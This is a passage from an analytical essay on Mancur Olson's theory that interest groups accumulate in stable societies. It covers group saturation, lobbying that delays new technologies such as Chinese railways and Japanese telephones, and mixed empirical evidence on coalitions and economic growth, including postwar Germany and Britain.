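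Their argument about very large groups is better. A doctor's office that free rides is about as unlikely to be noticed among 500 offices as among 20,000, so the share of offices that lobby should stop falling once a group is large. In their data, the share kept falling. They suggest that Olson's logic works best for groups with fewer than about 100 potential lobbies, and that crowding explains more in larger groups.

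Comparing states at one date can show how lobbying varies with the number of hospitals or insurers, but not whether groups would keep increasing if the same state stayed stable for another century. Records over time are better evidence for that, and most of them suggest that the number of groups levels off.

### What saturation leaves of Olson's claim

Olson's second implication is more believable for the first century or so after an upheaval than for later centuries. A young political system probably gains groups as it ages, but the evidence gives little reason to expect the number to grow without limit.

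But the ceiling can change. Baumgartner, Larsen-Price and colleagues (2011) found that the number of lobbyists working on an issue in the United States depends on government activity as well as on social movements and the economy. The number of congressional hearings had a larger effect than government spending, and much of the lobbying was a response to regulation. So the ceiling may rise if groups win new rules that give other people reasons to lobby. In the 2 percent example, 40 new groups a year instead of 20 would double the ceiling to 2,000.

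A guardian could also raise the limit on how many groups a society can sustain. If it made people rich and gave them more free time, groups would find money and volunteers more easily. But if only a few human overseers could interpret the mandate, groups would still have to compete for their limited attention.

#### Fewer and larger groups

Groups could also become more powerful even if their number stays stable or falls. Olson expected organizations to gain strength as they aged, and the average Swedish union grew 76-fold in less than a century. But by his reasoning, larger groups should be less harmful because they are more encompassing.

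The average Swedish union appears to have still been a narrow coalition by the sL test, even after decades of mergers. It had 46,143 members, about 1.1 percent of a workforce of 4.2 million. If its members had a similar share of national income, they would gain from any policy that cost society less than about $91 for each dollar they won.

Union sizes also vary widely around the average. Of the 201 Dutch unions that Unger and van Waarden counted in 1997, 163 had fewer than 5,000 members, while 15 unions in the main federations had 80 percent of all organized workers. Mergers had created a few large organizations and left many small ones. A large union can also contain smaller lobbies, as the Swedish shipyard workers may have shown, so an interest can persist after the union that represented it merges into a larger one.

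#### Accumulated rules

Privileges can keep accumulating after the number of groups stops growing. A group needs members, money and leaders every year, but a tariff or licensing law usually stays in force until somebody repeals it, even if the group that won it has disappeared. The firms it protects may not need to organize again unless someone threatens it.

Suppose each group in the 2 percent example wins one lasting privilege every 10 years, and nobody ever repeals one. The society then has about 10,000 privileges after 150 years and about 95,000 after 1,000. The number of groups rises by only 5 percent between those dates, so someone who counted only groups would conclude that accumulation had almost stopped.

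Repeal changes the result just as group closures do. If 2 percent of privileges ended each year, their number would level off at about 5,000. In a society that stays stable for a very long time, the rate at which privileges end could therefore matter more than the number of groups. A few privileges that have proved hard to repeal, such as American farm subsidies, don't show how long privileges last on average, just as a few old organizations don't show that groups rarely die.

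The tests described above counted groups, members or lobby registrations, but none counted privileges. Counting pages of regulation would be a poor substitute, because a page that grounds unsafe aircraft counts the same as a page that keeps competitors out of a profession. Regulations can also grow because there are more technologies to regulate. A better test would follow individual tariffs, licensing requirements and subsidies from the year they began, and record when each ended and who still benefited from it.

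## How coalitions slow adaptation

Distributional coalitions can delay change on purpose to protect an old way of doing things. They can also delay it unintentionally because joint decisions take time, and this unintended delay may hurt their own members.

### Slow decisions and crowded agendas

A firm can change its prices with only its manager's approval, but an association may need most of its members to agree, and they may take a long time even when the change would benefit all of them. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter by the economists James Buchanan and Gordon Tullock on Econlib, gives two reasons: people may have different ideas of the common good, or each may want as much as possible for himself. A member who would gain from a deal can still hold out for a larger share of the gains.

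Delays of this kind can grow very quickly with the size of the group. Suppose each member has an 80 percent chance of accepting a proposal in any given month, whatever the others do. If all members must accept in the same month, agreement takes on average about nine months in a group of ten and about seven years in a group of twenty. This is close to a worst case, because real members persuade one another and majority voting would be much faster.

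Slow decisions also crowd the agenda. If an association's council can settle 20 matters a year and 25 arise, 50 will be waiting after ten years. The council has good reason to start with whatever affects its members' incomes now and to put off a proposal from an outsider with a new product.

But slowness can also weaken a coalition. If an association takes two years to agree on a campaign against a new product, the product may already be in wide use. Slow bargaining delays changes that need the group's consent, but it helps changes that go ahead by default, because the group may not act in time to stop them. So Olson's claim that coalitions decide slowly supports his claim that they slow adaptation, but only where they have something like a veto.

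### Closed entry and fixed prices

If 10 firms split a $1 million gain and let in an eleventh, each firm's share falls from $100,000 to about $91,000. The original 10 therefore have a reason to keep newcomers out, including those with a better method.

Olson also expected successful coalitions to limit the range of incomes and values among their members. Similar people agree sooner, so this makes bargaining somewhat faster. It also leaves the group with fewer members who would gain from something new.

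Coalitions fix prices more often than quantities. *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* explains that it is easier to check what others charge than how much they produce. When costs change, the members must bargain again to update the fixed price. Suppose a new method cuts the cost of a $100 service from $80 to $50. A firm outside a cartel could charge $80 and take customers from its rivals, who would have to copy the method or shrink. A firm inside the cartel can adopt the method and keep the extra $30, but it can't cut its price to grow, so its rivals are under much less pressure to follow.

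Cartels that limit output can discourage new equipment more directly. *Lobbies and Technology Diffusion* (Comin and Hobijn, 2005) describes a Japanese cement cartel whose members had to cut output by 55 percent in 1932. At the same profit per ton, a new machine would then earn less than half what it could at full capacity. A few companies with more modern machinery left the cartel to expand. The cartel appealed to the government, which forced these companies to accept the limits in December 1934.

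Coalitions may also defend jobs and capital in failing industries. *How Rich Countries Die* (Greenspun, 2009), a summary of Olson's book, quotes Olson's argument that bailouts delay the movement of resources to more productive uses. The workers and owners of a failing shipyard know what they stand to lose, but nobody lobbies for the firms that would have hired those workers, because those firms may not exist yet.

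### Complicated rules

Olson's ninth implication is that regulation grows more complex as coalitions accumulate. Each group wants an exception or special provision for itself and bears almost none of the burden of a longer rulebook. Officials then write more rules to close the gaps the exceptions open. Lawyers and consultants who earn their living by understanding the rules have little reason to want them simplified.

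A newcomer has to satisfy all these rules. If a product needs 20 approvals, one after another, and each takes two months, the process will take more than three years even if nobody objects.

Established firms may not mind a costly requirement if it burdens smaller competitors more. A requirement that costs $1 million adds $1 to the price of each item for a firm that sells a million of them, and $100 for a firm that sells 10,000.

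### When an old technology can buy delay

Comin and Hobijn built a three-period model of deliberate obstruction, partly inspired by Olson. In the first period, only the old technology exists, and its producer can pay legislators to pass a regulation that will make the new technology more expensive. The new technology arrives in the second period. By the third, it has become so cheap to make that it outcompetes the old one even with the regulation in place, so the old producer can only delay it. The new producer can't outbid the old one in the first period because it isn't in business yet.

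The old producer succeeds only if two conditions hold. The regulation must be enough to make buyers stay with the old technology, which requires

d × (a / (a + τ))^α < 1.

Here d is how productive the new technology is compared with the old, a is the initial cost of making a unit of either, and τ is the cost that the regulation adds to each new unit. The exponent α, between 0 and 1, measures how strongly output responds to using more units.

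The old producer must also be able to afford the legislators' price:

Π ≥ 2b(1 − β) + S.

Π is its profit from keeping the market for one more period, and b is what a period in office is worth to the legislators. We can read β as their chance of staying in office for the two periods left after they pass the regulation. S is the immediate cost of getting around the courts and other institutions. Delay occurs when the new technology is only moderately better and the political cost of obstructing it is low.

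For example, suppose the old and new machines each cost $100 to make, the regulation adds $50 to each new one, and α is 0.5. If the new machine is 10 percent more productive, the left side of the first condition is about 0.90, so buyers stay with the old one. If it is 30 percent more productive, the left side is about 1.06, so buyers switch despite the regulation, and lobbying for it would waste money. Buyers switch when the new machine is more than about 22 percent more productive.

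In the 10 percent case, the old producer can charge about $124 before buyers switch. If it sells 200,000 machines, it makes about $4.8 million. Suppose a period in office is worth $10 million to the legislators, S is $1 million, and they have a 90 percent chance of staying in office if they pass the regulation. Their price is 2 × $10 million × 0.1 + $1 million, or $3 million, which the old producer can afford. If voters would punish them more, leaving a 70 percent chance, the price rises to $7 million, which the old producer can't afford, so the new machine arrives on time.

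The old producer also needs profits to spend on lobbying. Comin and Hobijn argue that industries that are cheap to enter have many competing producers with little profit to defend. Olson's theory gives another reason to expect less lobbying in these industries, because many small producers would free ride on one another.

### Railways in China and telephones in Japan

In the second half of the 19th century, China moved coal and rice by river and canal. Railways were an improvement, but they cut freight costs by less than half where boats could go. Junk owners had a lot to lose from railways, and so did officials who profited from the boats that carried the rice tribute. Comin and Hobijn cite histories in which opponents blew up bridges and builders could not get permits, good terrain, or permission to use foreign parts. By 1899 China had 829 kilometers of railway. Spain, with about a nineteenth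 of China's area, had 13 times as much.

Spain and Portugal were almost as autocratic as China for at least part of this period. But Comin and Hobijn classify them as countries without navigable rivers, where railways had no close competitor, and both gave railway builders tax breaks and duty-free imports. Railways also spread quickly in Belgium, which had many canals but was among the most democratic countries in Europe. Only China combined a strong competitor to railways with a government that was easy to influence, and the model predicts delay when both conditions hold.

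The comparison is suggestive, but these countries differed in many other ways. For example, a Chinese government worried about foreign armies moving inland could have refused a permit for that reason.

The second case is Japan between 1932 and 1945, when the military controlled the government. Japan had just caught up with France in telephones per person. Once Japanese equipment makers had learned enough from their foreign partners to nearly match them, they lobbied to keep foreign investors out. The gap with France opened again and did not close until 1960. The Japanese kept sending telegrams throughout the 1930s, while the French had been sending fewer since about 1920.

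This case fits the model less well than the railways do. The lobbyists were domestic manufacturers who wanted protection from foreign ones, whereas in the model they would be telegraph companies trying to stop the telephone. Japan also spent much of the period at war, which could have slowed the adoption of telephones even without lobbying.

### Twenty technologies in 23 countries

Lobbying is hard to measure directly, especially over two centuries. The causes of slow technology adoption are also hard to separate, because poverty, poor schools and bad government can all act at once. So Comin and Hobijn compared technologies that had a close predecessor with technologies that did not. If producers of the older technology cause delay, a government that is easy to influence should slow the adoption of the telephone, which competed with the telegraph, more than that of the telegraph, which was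 vastly better than the mail. Anything that slows both equally does not affect the comparison.

Their data cover 20 technologies in 23 industrial economies over 215 years, although gaps left only about 2,400 five-year averages for the main tests. China is not among the 23. These examples show how they sorted the technologies:

| New technology | Improvement on its predecessor | Close predecessor? |
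|---|---|---|
| Bessemer steel | Five tons in half an hour, instead of 50 pounds in two weeks | No |
| Telegraph | New York to Chicago in five minutes, instead of ten days | No |
| Telephone | About three times as fast as the telegraph | Yes |
| Mobile phone | 34 percent more productive, according to users | Yes |
| Steamship | 20 percent faster than sailing ships by 1893 | Yes |

Whether a technology had a close predecessor was sometimes a matter of judgment. Aircraft count as having one, even though they were four or five times as fast as trains. Industrial robots, which raised productivity by up to about four times, are classed as having no close predecessor, partly because they could do things that nobody could do before.

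Comin and Hobijn expected legislators to be cheaper to influence under military governments and where legislatures were more independent, and more expensive to influence in democracies and where courts worked well. The table gives the extra effect of each of these four conditions on the adoption of technologies with a close predecessor. A negative number means slower adoption.

| Institution, measured five years earlier | Main estimate | Allowing errors to persist over time | Using only changes within countries |
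|---|---|---|---|
| Democracy, per point on a 10-point scale | +0.13 | +0.07 | +0.05 (not significant) |
| Military government | −1.19 | −0.45 | −0.49 (not significant) |
| Legislative independence, per point on a 0–3 scale | −0.35 | −0.11 | −0.36 |
| Effective courts, per point on a 10-point scale | +0.09 | +0.06 | No estimate possible |

Most of the technologies are measured on a logarithmic scale. For these, an estimate of −1.19 means that military government was associated with about 70 percent less adoption of technologies with a close predecessor, relative to its effect on the others. An estimate of −0.45 means about 36 percent less. Comin and Hobijn write that the estimates in the second column "decline a little", which seems to understate the drop. Military governments also make up only about 2 percent of the observations in their full data set.

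All the estimates have the signs the model predicts. The result for legislatures is the most impressive, because people usually think of an independent legislature as a mark of good government, so a general theory that good government speeds up technology would predict the opposite sign. The legislature estimate is also the only one in the last column that remains statistically significant. Counting only predecessors that were expensive to produce, such as railways and telegraph networks, made the results slightly stronger.

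The result for democracy is harder to interpret. In one version of the test, each extra point of democracy went with 0.10 less adoption of technologies that had no predecessor whose producers might have fought them. For technologies that did have one, an additional effect of +0.12 roughly offset this. Democracies therefore adopted those technologies at about the same rate as other countries, but adopted the others more slowly. The model predicts no difference for the others, and Comin and Hobijn treat the slower adoption as irrelevant to their test.

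"Lobbies and Technology Diffusion" (Comin and Hobijn, 2009) concludes that lobbying accounts for about half of the variation in how far countries adopted technologies with a close predecessor. This estimate compares a "dispersion" of 0.46 with a variance of 0.9. If the 0.46 is a standard deviation, the comparison should use its square, 0.21, which lowers the share to about 24 percent.

Political control could also explain part of the pattern. The technologies with a close predecessor include telephones, cars, radio and television, which let ordinary people talk, travel and hear the news. A military government might restrict these to protect itself, whatever the old producers wanted. If only expensive predecessors count, radio and television move to the other group and the results still hold, but telephones and cars remain in the group with a predecessor.

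The study is still the best evidence here that producers of old technologies slow down new ones. But it doesn't show whether this gets worse as a society ages, because it didn't count groups or measure how long each country had been stable.

### Delay without capture

A slow approval may not be the work of a lobby. In *Political Institutions, Public Policy and Economic Growth*, Lane and Ersson (1986) point out that it is unclear how to observe a distributional coalition or assess its influence. They also report a complaint that extra assumptions could always save Olson's theory from refutation. The same complaint applies to inferring a hidden coalition from the delay itself.

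Delay often has more innocent causes. *The Rise and Decline and Rise Again of Mancur Olson* quotes a thread by the journalist Ezra Klein about parklets, small public seating areas that replace parking spaces. Some raised fire safety concerns, some were hard for disabled people to use, and the transport agency was losing revenue. Klein thought that most such decisions made sense individually, even though hardly anyone liked the outcome. Officials fear being blamed for an unlikely accident more than for a delay. This kind of delay can occur without any coalition gaining from it, although the transport agency did have a stake because it was losing revenue.

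Safety checks can justify a long delay. Suppose a technology would bring $100 million in benefits a year but has a 10 percent chance of a hidden defect that would do $2 billion of harm. A year of testing that would reveal the defect costs $100 million in lost benefits but prevents $200 million of expected harm. A second year isn't worth it if it has only a 2 percent chance of catching another such defect, because it would prevent just $40 million of expected harm. Longer tests make more sense when a mistake would be hard to undo, as some changes to a guardian's mandate might be.

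Compensating the losers can take time too. In the machine example, the old producer makes $1.8 million after paying the legislators, so the new producer could offer it $2 million not to lobby. Comin and Hobijn note that such a deal would make society better off but would be hard to enforce. The old producer might take the money and lobby anyway. A government that spent two years working out a fair scheme would delay the new machine even if no interest group had captured the government.

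Knowing why a delay happened isn't enough to judge whether it was worthwhile. An established producer may pay for a campaign about a real danger, and an honest regulator may insist on useless tests. Records of payments and meetings help explain why a delay happened. To judge whether it was worthwhile, we need to know what people learned while they waited and what they lost by waiting.

A rule's terms can also help show whether its purpose is safety, since a safety rule should treat the same hazard the same way in old and new products. From late 1935, Japanese cotton mills had to cut production more on newly installed spindles than on old ones, which is hard to explain on safety grounds. It also helps if regulators say in advance which test result would end the delay, and then keep to it. If other countries have used a product for ten years without harm, the case for more testing is weaker,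 and competition from those countries may reduce resistance anyway.

Comparing technologies can also help distinguish honest caution from obstruction by coalitions. Honest caution should delay the least familiar technologies most. Comin and Hobijn found that where legislators were easy to influence, the extra delay affected technologies that resembled older ones, which caution doesn't easily explain.

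Finally, we can look at what happens when a group loses its influence. After the Second World War, Japan gradually relaxed its restrictions on imported technology, and telephones, cars and aircraft spread very quickly. This is consistent with obstruction having slowed their adoption, but the country's recovery from the war may also explain it. A cleaner test would be a case where only the group's influence changed and the safety evidence stayed the same.

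## Whether stability and interest groups reduce economic growth

If coalitions accumulate in stable places and slow the spread of new methods, the places that have been stable longest should grow most slowly. Economists and political scientists have tested this many times since 1982, mostly by comparing American states or rich countries, and their results disagree. Coalitions are hard to measure, and their effect is hard to separate from the fast growth that poor places can achieve by copying rich ones.

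### Olson's comparison of American states

Olson ran his statistical tests on the American states, which differ in fewer ways than countries do because they share a currency, a federal government and a common market. Besides the link between a state's age and its union membership, Heckelman reports that income grew more slowly in older states and in states with more union members.

Olson counted the ages of the former Confederate states from 1865 rather than from statehood, because he thought Reconstruction, the remaking of Southern government after the Civil War, had rebuilt their institutions. This considerably changes the order of the states by age. Virginia joined the Union in 1788 and California in 1850, but on Olson's dates Virginia was the younger of the two in 1965, at 100 years old to California's 115.

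The South was also poor and growing fast, so the dating helps Olson's theory. But Rosser reports that Olson still found a strong negative relationship between a state's time in the Union and its growth when he excluded the Confederate states. The older states also had older industries, though. A state with many aging textile mills might grow slowly because the mills had lost customers, whether or not the state had many coalitions.

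Union membership is a poor measure of the strength of coalitions in general. It leaves out trade associations, professional bodies and cartels. If employers are organized well enough to win a law that weakens unions, their state will wrongly appear to have weak interest groups. Membership also doesn't show how much power a union has. Only about one in ten employees in France belongs to a union, but collective agreements cover nearly all employees.

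A state's age is easy to measure, but it isn't a measure of coalitions. Massachusetts will always be 62 years older than California, so following the two states for longer doesn't help separate the effect of age from that of other lasting differences, such as climate. If the number of groups levels off after a century or so, as most records suggest, age should stop mattering for states older than that, which most were by the 1960s.

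### Catch-up growth

The main rival explanation is catch-up growth. A poor country can copy machines and methods from richer countries, which is cheaper than inventing them. A country that has lost its factories in a war may still have the engineers who know how to run them, so each new factory adds a lot to output. In both cases growth slows as the country closes the gap.

In a common version of the idea, a country's extra growth is

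c × ln(Y* / Y),

where Y is its income per person, Y* is the leading country's income per person, and c is the speed at which the gap closes. Economists often put c at about 2 percent a year. A country with half the leader's income would then grow about 1.4 percentage points a year faster than the leader. At 80 percent of the leader's income, the bonus would be about 0.4 points.

Suppose the country with half the leader's income had a revolution 20 years ago, while the leader has been at peace for two centuries. A researcher who looked only at their political histories would wrongly attribute the whole 1.4-point difference in growth to the removal of coalitions. The same mistake is easy to make with the American states, because starting income alone accounts for most of the differences in their income growth.

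Lane and Ersson tried to separate the effects of catch-up and coalitions on growth in 24 members of the OECD. Five of these countries averaged more than 5 percent growth a year between 1961 and 1983: Greece, Japan, Portugal, Spain and Turkey. All five had started out relatively poor. West Germany, one of Olson's main examples of a country that grew fast after a war had destroyed its coalitions, averaged less than 3.3 percent, in the same band as Britain, Sweden and Switzerland. Catch-up predicts this slower growth if Germany had largely recovered by 1961. Coalitions have a harder time explaining it, because Olson expected them to take much longer to return.

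But starting income explained less than half of the variation in growth between these countries. Lane and Ersson then added the economist Kwang Choi's index of how long each country's political institutions had lasted without a break. Countries with older institutions grew more slowly even after allowing for starting income, and the index mattered more than starting income. Allowing for the size of the service sector, where productivity may be harder to raise, made no difference.

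This supports Olson, but the index incorporates an older measure of when each country modernized and is closely correlated with it (−0.75). The index may therefore partly capture how long ago a country industrialized, and early industrialization could slow later growth for reasons unrelated to coalitions.

Lane and Ersson also found that growth varied much more from year to year than from country to country. Coalitions change too slowly to explain a boom followed by a recession, so much of the variation in growth depends on something else. Countries' average growth over longer periods wasn't very stable either. The correlation between their growth in 1961–70 and in 1971–83 was 0.52, so the earlier figures account for only about 27 percent of the variation in the later ones.

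### Later tests of the states

Olson's state data came from the 1960s. Oates and Wallis (1988), in *Does Economic Sclerosis Set in With Age?*, used data covering the twentieth century and found no convincing evidence that older states grew more slowly, other things being equal. They also found that younger states typically had relatively large governments, the opposite of what one would expect from Olson's ninth implication.

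Oates and Wallis found support for Olson in only one version of their test, in which they attributed all migration between states to coalitions. Suppose income per person grows by 2 percent a year in an old state and in a young one, but 1 percent of the old state's people leave each year while the young state's population grows by 1 percent. Total income then grows by about 1 percent in the old state and 3 percent in the young one. This difference is evidence for Olson if closed professions and union rules drove people out, but not if they left for warmer winters. Oates and Wallis thought the difficulty of telling these kinds of migration apart was a formidable obstacle to any test.

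Gray and Lowery (1988), in *Interest Group Politics and Economic Growth in the U.S. States*, objected that Olson's tests neglected the long causal chain in his argument. Groups have to form, gain influence and change policy before they can slow growth, and a correlation between a state's age and its growth doesn't test those steps. Gray and Lowery built a fuller model with new measures of influence, applied it to the late 1970s and early 1980s, and found effects quite different from those Olson's theory predicts.

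That result is also disputed. In *How much do interest groups influence state economic growth?* (Brace, Cohen and colleagues, 1989), Brace and Cohen argue that the model exaggerates the role of group size and leaves out important outside influences on growth, while Gray and Lowery defend the model. A few years that included two recessions is also a short period in which to look for slow institutional decay.

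The result most favorable to Olson comes from *Special Interest Groups and Economic Growth in the United States* (Dincer, 2012). The paper uses Clive Thomas and Ronald Hrebenar's classification of states into five categories by the power of their interest groups. Over a decade, median income grew almost 12 percentage points less in states where interest groups were dominant than in states in the second-weakest category.

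This is more than one percentage point a year, which seems too large for states that trade freely and share federal law. If two states started equally rich and one grew by 20 percent a decade while the other grew by 8 percent, the first would be almost three times as rich after a century. Dincer reports that the result holds after correcting for the possibility that slow growth strengthens groups. But the classification depends on experts' judgment, and they may be more likely to call groups dominant in a state that is doing badly.

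Cole (2014), in *Short- and long-term growth effects of special interest groups*, found that higher union membership was associated with faster long-run growth until it reached 15.8 percent of employees, and with slower growth beyond that. The full effect took about eight years to appear. The data cover 48 states from 1975 to 2004, and the preferred model controls for starting income.

Olson's theory predicts nearly the opposite shape. If small unions do little harm, middling ones do the most and encompassing ones show restraint, growth should fall and then recover as membership rises. Lane and Ersson looked for this U-shaped curve among OECD countries and found little sign of it except in the 1960s, and then only if they included Spain and Portugal, where authoritarian governments coexisted with high union membership. Membership never exceeded 38.7 percent in Cole's data, so growth might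 recover at levels higher than the data cover. But that wouldn't explain why growth rose with membership below 15.8 percent.

Political competition could also affect growth independently of coalitions. Besley, Persson and Sturm (2010), in *Political Competition, Policy and Growth*, found that American states with little political competition had higher taxes, lower capital spending and slower income growth. One party dominated most Southern states until the 1960s. The South's later growth might therefore be due more to competitive elections than to any change in its interest groups in 1865.

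### Comparisons between countries

Wilson, Coates and Heckelman (2011), in *Special-Interest Groups and Growth*, counted interest groups directly instead of relying on union membership or political age. Their sample has 169 observations from 86 countries at two points in time. In countries with more groups, the economy, the capital stock and productivity all grew more slowly. The productivity result is more relevant to Olson's seventh implication than the capital result, because high union wages could discourage investment without blocking any new technology.

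This is probably the best single test, since it measures groups themselves and covers far more countries than Lane and Ersson did. Its weakness is that it counts groups, and Unger and van Waarden argue that more associations do not necessarily have more political influence. Fifty small associations that disagree may get less from a government than a single large one.

Bakırtaş and Çetin (2017), in *Special Interest Groups and Economic Growth Nexus*, also found that interest groups reduced long-run growth in OECD countries as a whole between 1990 and 2011. Their results for individual countries varied.

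In *Are Interest Groups the Source of Our Economic Woes?*, the sociologist Lane Kenworthy plotted growth since 1973 in 20 rich countries, adjusted for catch-up, against the time since each country's last major disruption. He even counted the Thatcher and Reagan governments and New Zealand's reforms of the late 1980s as disruptions. Growth was no faster in countries with more recent disruptions and no slower in countries with more union members.

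This counts against a large effect, but 20 countries are too few to rule out a modest one. Suppose other causes make countries' average growth rates vary with a standard deviation of one percentage point, so that about two-thirds of countries fall within a point of the average. If 10 countries have strong coalitions that lower growth by half a percentage point a year and 10 have weak ones, a standard statistical test would miss the difference about four times out of five. With 86 countries split evenly, it would find the difference about six times out of ten. So Kenworthy and Wilson and colleagues could both have reported their data correctly even if coalitions slow growth a little.

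Olson's theory also implies that growth prospects are best in countries that have had a recent upheaval and can expect a long calm. Less stability isn't always better because, as Heckelman points out, constant upheaval gives groups new openings to seek favors. A test for a straight-line relationship between years of stability and growth could miss this pattern.

Interest groups may also have an economic benefit. Heckelman and Wilson (2014), in *Interest Groups and the "Rise and Decline" of Growth*, found that countries with more groups had steadier growth. Volatile growth hinders development, so protection against sharp swings might partly make up for slower growth.

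### Cause, effect and measurement

Interest groups and slow growth could be correlated because slow growth creates interest groups. When an industry is shrinking, its owners have more reason to seek a tariff and its workers to fight for the remaining jobs. A researcher would then find more lobbying in declining regions than in booming ones, even if the lobbying had done no damage.

Growth can also create interest groups, as Bischoff's results on economic development suggest. If fast growth attracts groups and groups then slow growth, the two effects could cancel out in the data and hide the harm groups do.

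Measuring interest groups before measuring growth only partly rules out reverse causation, because firms may start lobbying as soon as they see a decline coming. Ideally, researchers would find an event that weakened coalitions for reasons unrelated to the economy and changed nothing else. Defeat in war is the obvious candidate, but war also destroys factories, so catch-up growth would follow even if coalitions had no effect.

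Pryor (1987), in *Testing Olson*, examined two early tests and found problems with their samples, design and measures. The main difficulty was finding variables that measure both how strong and how encompassing interest groups are. Pryor concluded that researchers were far from a satisfactory test.

Counting groups directly has resolved only part of this complaint. Suppose two countries each have 100 unions. In one, a national federation bargains for nearly all workers, and in the other, each union bargains alone. Olson would expect the first country to do better, but the count would be the same for both.

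### What the reviews conclude

In 2007, Heckelman reviewed more than 50 works and concluded that the evidence generally, but not universally, supported Olson's theory. Statistical tests and case studies of single countries supported it about equally. Heckelman found no systematic bias for or against the theory by method, publication outlet or where the authors worked.

The evidence is weaker than the number of supporting works suggests, because the works are not independent. Many tests compare the same rich countries over the same postwar decades, when the defeated countries were also catching up. If catch-up growth biased one such test, it probably biased others. Journals may also favor papers that find an effect.

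Hager's *Special Interest Groups and Growth* (2020) used a meta-regression to look for features of earlier studies that affected their results. Part of the analysis used individual regression results from those studies. Hager concluded that the theory was too broad and complex for econometric methods to cover, and that a proper test should also examine the institutions involved.

That conclusion is reasonable for the theory as a whole, which has nine implications. But the narrower claim that countries with more interest groups grow more slowly is simple enough to test, and the largest sample discussed here supports it. If defenders accepted favorable regressions and dismissed unfavorable ones as too crude, no result could count against the theory.

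*Lobbying and Macroeconomic Development* (Hager 2023) reviews the case studies and regressions again, with more attention to how researchers quantify Olson's concepts. *Lobbying, Growth and Inequality* (Lima, Sequeira and Afonso 2025) describes the evidence as often mixed or inconclusive. It suggests that tests should distinguish between firms lobbying for policies that increase demand for their products and firms lobbying simply for higher profits at others' expense.

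In Lima and colleagues' mathematical model, the first kind of lobbying raises growth and the second lowers it. Lobbying for profits raises the cost of entering the market with a new invention by a larger proportion than it raises profits, so fewer firms invent anything. For example, if lobbying raised profits by 10 percent and entry costs by 15 percent, the return on a new invention would fall by about 4 percent. Lima and colleagues assumed this effect, so the model is not evidence that lobbying lowers growth in practice. But the difference between the two kinds may be one reason why tests that combine all lobbying disagree.

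It is more likely than not that powerful interest groups slow growth somewhat. There is less evidence that growth keeps falling as a society ages, which is the claim that matters most for a civilization at permanent peace. Lane and Ersson found a relationship of this kind between age and growth, but neither Oates and Wallis nor Kenworthy did.

### What a modest effect would add up to

Even an effect too small for most of these tests to detect could matter if it lasted. The table shows how much an economy grows over 100 years at different growth rates.

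| Annual growth | Income after 100 years, as a multiple of the starting level | Shortfall compared with 2% growth |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0% | 7.2 | None |
| 1.9% | 6.6 | 9% |
| 1.5% | 4.4 | 39% |
| 1.0% | 2.7 | 63% |

These figures assume that the slower rate lasts for the whole century. If coalitions cut annual growth from 2 percent to 1.5 percent for 20 years and then did no further damage, the economy would stay about 9 percent poorer than it would otherwise have been. A regression on a few decades of data can't easily distinguish a temporary slowdown from a permanent one.

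Catch-up growth would also limit the damage to any one country. Suppose coalitions reduce a country's growth by half a percentage point a year, but it can copy a leader that has no such coalitions, and the gap closes at 2 percent a year as in the earlier formula. The country falls behind until the extra growth from copying offsets the loss from its coalitions, which happens at about 78 percent of the leader's income. After a century it is about 19 percent behind, compared with 39 percent without catch-up growth. It would fall further behind if its coalitions also blocked the technologies it wanted to copy.

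If a guardian protected all of civilization and the same coalitions operated everywhere, no country would have a richer one to copy. A permanent loss of half a percentage point of annual growth would then compound without limit unless the guardian or someone else supplied the missing innovations.

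## Whether war removes coalitions, and what else has done so

Olson thought sclerosis could end. Econlib quotes his prediction that countries whose distributional coalitions have been weakened or abolished by totalitarian government or foreign occupation should grow relatively quickly once they have "a free and stable legal order". His main examples were West Germany and Japan after the Second World War.

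### Germany, Japan and Britain

Olson used Britain as a contrast. According to The Economist's obituary of him, on LittleSis' *Mancur Olson*, Britain also suffered physical damage in the war but kept many of its old institutions. If rebuilding alone produced an economic miracle, Britain should have had at least a small one.

But Germany had far more to rebuild. By the growth rates that Unger and van Waarden report, German output fell by almost half between 1938 and 1948, while British output rose by about 16 percent. German output then had to grow by about 86 percent to return to its 1938 level. It grew by 7.3 percent a year in the decade after 1948, compared with 2.4 percent in Britain, and part of that difference would have appeared even if every German cartel had survived.

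Olson's account of Britain doesn't depend on the war. Rosser reports that Olson thought Britain had been falling behind Germany and the United States since the middle of the 19th century. Recovery from bombing can't explain that, although catch-up growth might.

His most direct evidence on the groups themselves is their age. Of the associations that existed in 1973, 51 percent in Britain dated from before 1939, compared with 37 percent in France, 24 percent in West Germany and 19 percent in Japan. He would expect this order, since France was occupied for four years, while Germany and Japan lost the war and the victors remade their institutions.

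But the share of old groups depends on how many new ones form as well as how many old ones close. Suppose two countries each have 500 associations in 1939, and none of them ever closes. If 480 more form in the first country by 1973, 51 percent of its associations will be old. If about 1,580 more form in the second, only 24 percent will be old, even though the war destroyed none of them. Fast economic growth could account for the extra associations.

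Even the low figures are not very low. After Nazi rule, defeat and occupation, nearly a quarter of West German associations still dated from before the war. Olson's argument seems to require something closer to complete removal.

### Wartime governments as founders

Unger and van Waarden think war creates coalitions, whereas Olson thought it removed them. A government at war needs to ration raw materials, issue export licenses and find out what each industry can produce. Dealing with one association is much easier than dealing with hundreds of firms, so wartime governments encouraged industries to organize and gave the new associations public tasks. When the tasks ended, most of the associations stayed and lobbied. The United States was the only country where many disbanded.

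The counts of new trade associations show this clearly for the First World War:

| Country | Founded 1910–14 | Founded 1915–19 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | 100 | 279 |
| United States | 96 | 173 |
| Canada | 15 | 49 |

The Netherlands was neutral in the First World War, so economic disruption from a war between other countries was enough to prompt new associations there. The predecessors of the main business federations in Britain, Germany and France also formed between 1916 and 1920, at their governments' request. The pattern is weaker for the Second World War. The number of associations founded in Canada rose from 37 in 1935–39 to 61 in 1940–44, but in the United States it rose only from 164 to 170.

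Most of this is compatible with Olson. He expected defeat, occupation and dictatorship to break up coalitions, but had no reason to expect the same from a war that a country won or stayed out of. If victory left Britain with more associations than before, that strengthens his explanation of British decline. The remaining disagreement is about countries whose political systems collapsed.

The evidence that war removes coalitions is mixed. In one comparison of nine countries, the Second World War broke up the existing system of associations only in Germany and the Netherlands, where this happened twice. The Nazis dissolved or absorbed the voluntary associations and replaced them with compulsory ones, which disappeared when the Nazis lost. Many postwar associations then continued either a prewar body or a Nazi one.

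In a sample from 1985, business associations averaged 67 years old in West Germany, 64 in Austria and 58 in Britain. But Unger and van Waarden counted direct predecessors, so an association that the Nazis dissolved and its members revived kept its original founding date. If Olson's figures treat such revivals as new, both sets of numbers could be right. The samples are also small, with only 17 associations from Austria. And associations were neither consistently older nor consistently younger in countries with more upheaval, since Swiss associations were as old as Austrian ones and Dutch ones averaged only 48 years.

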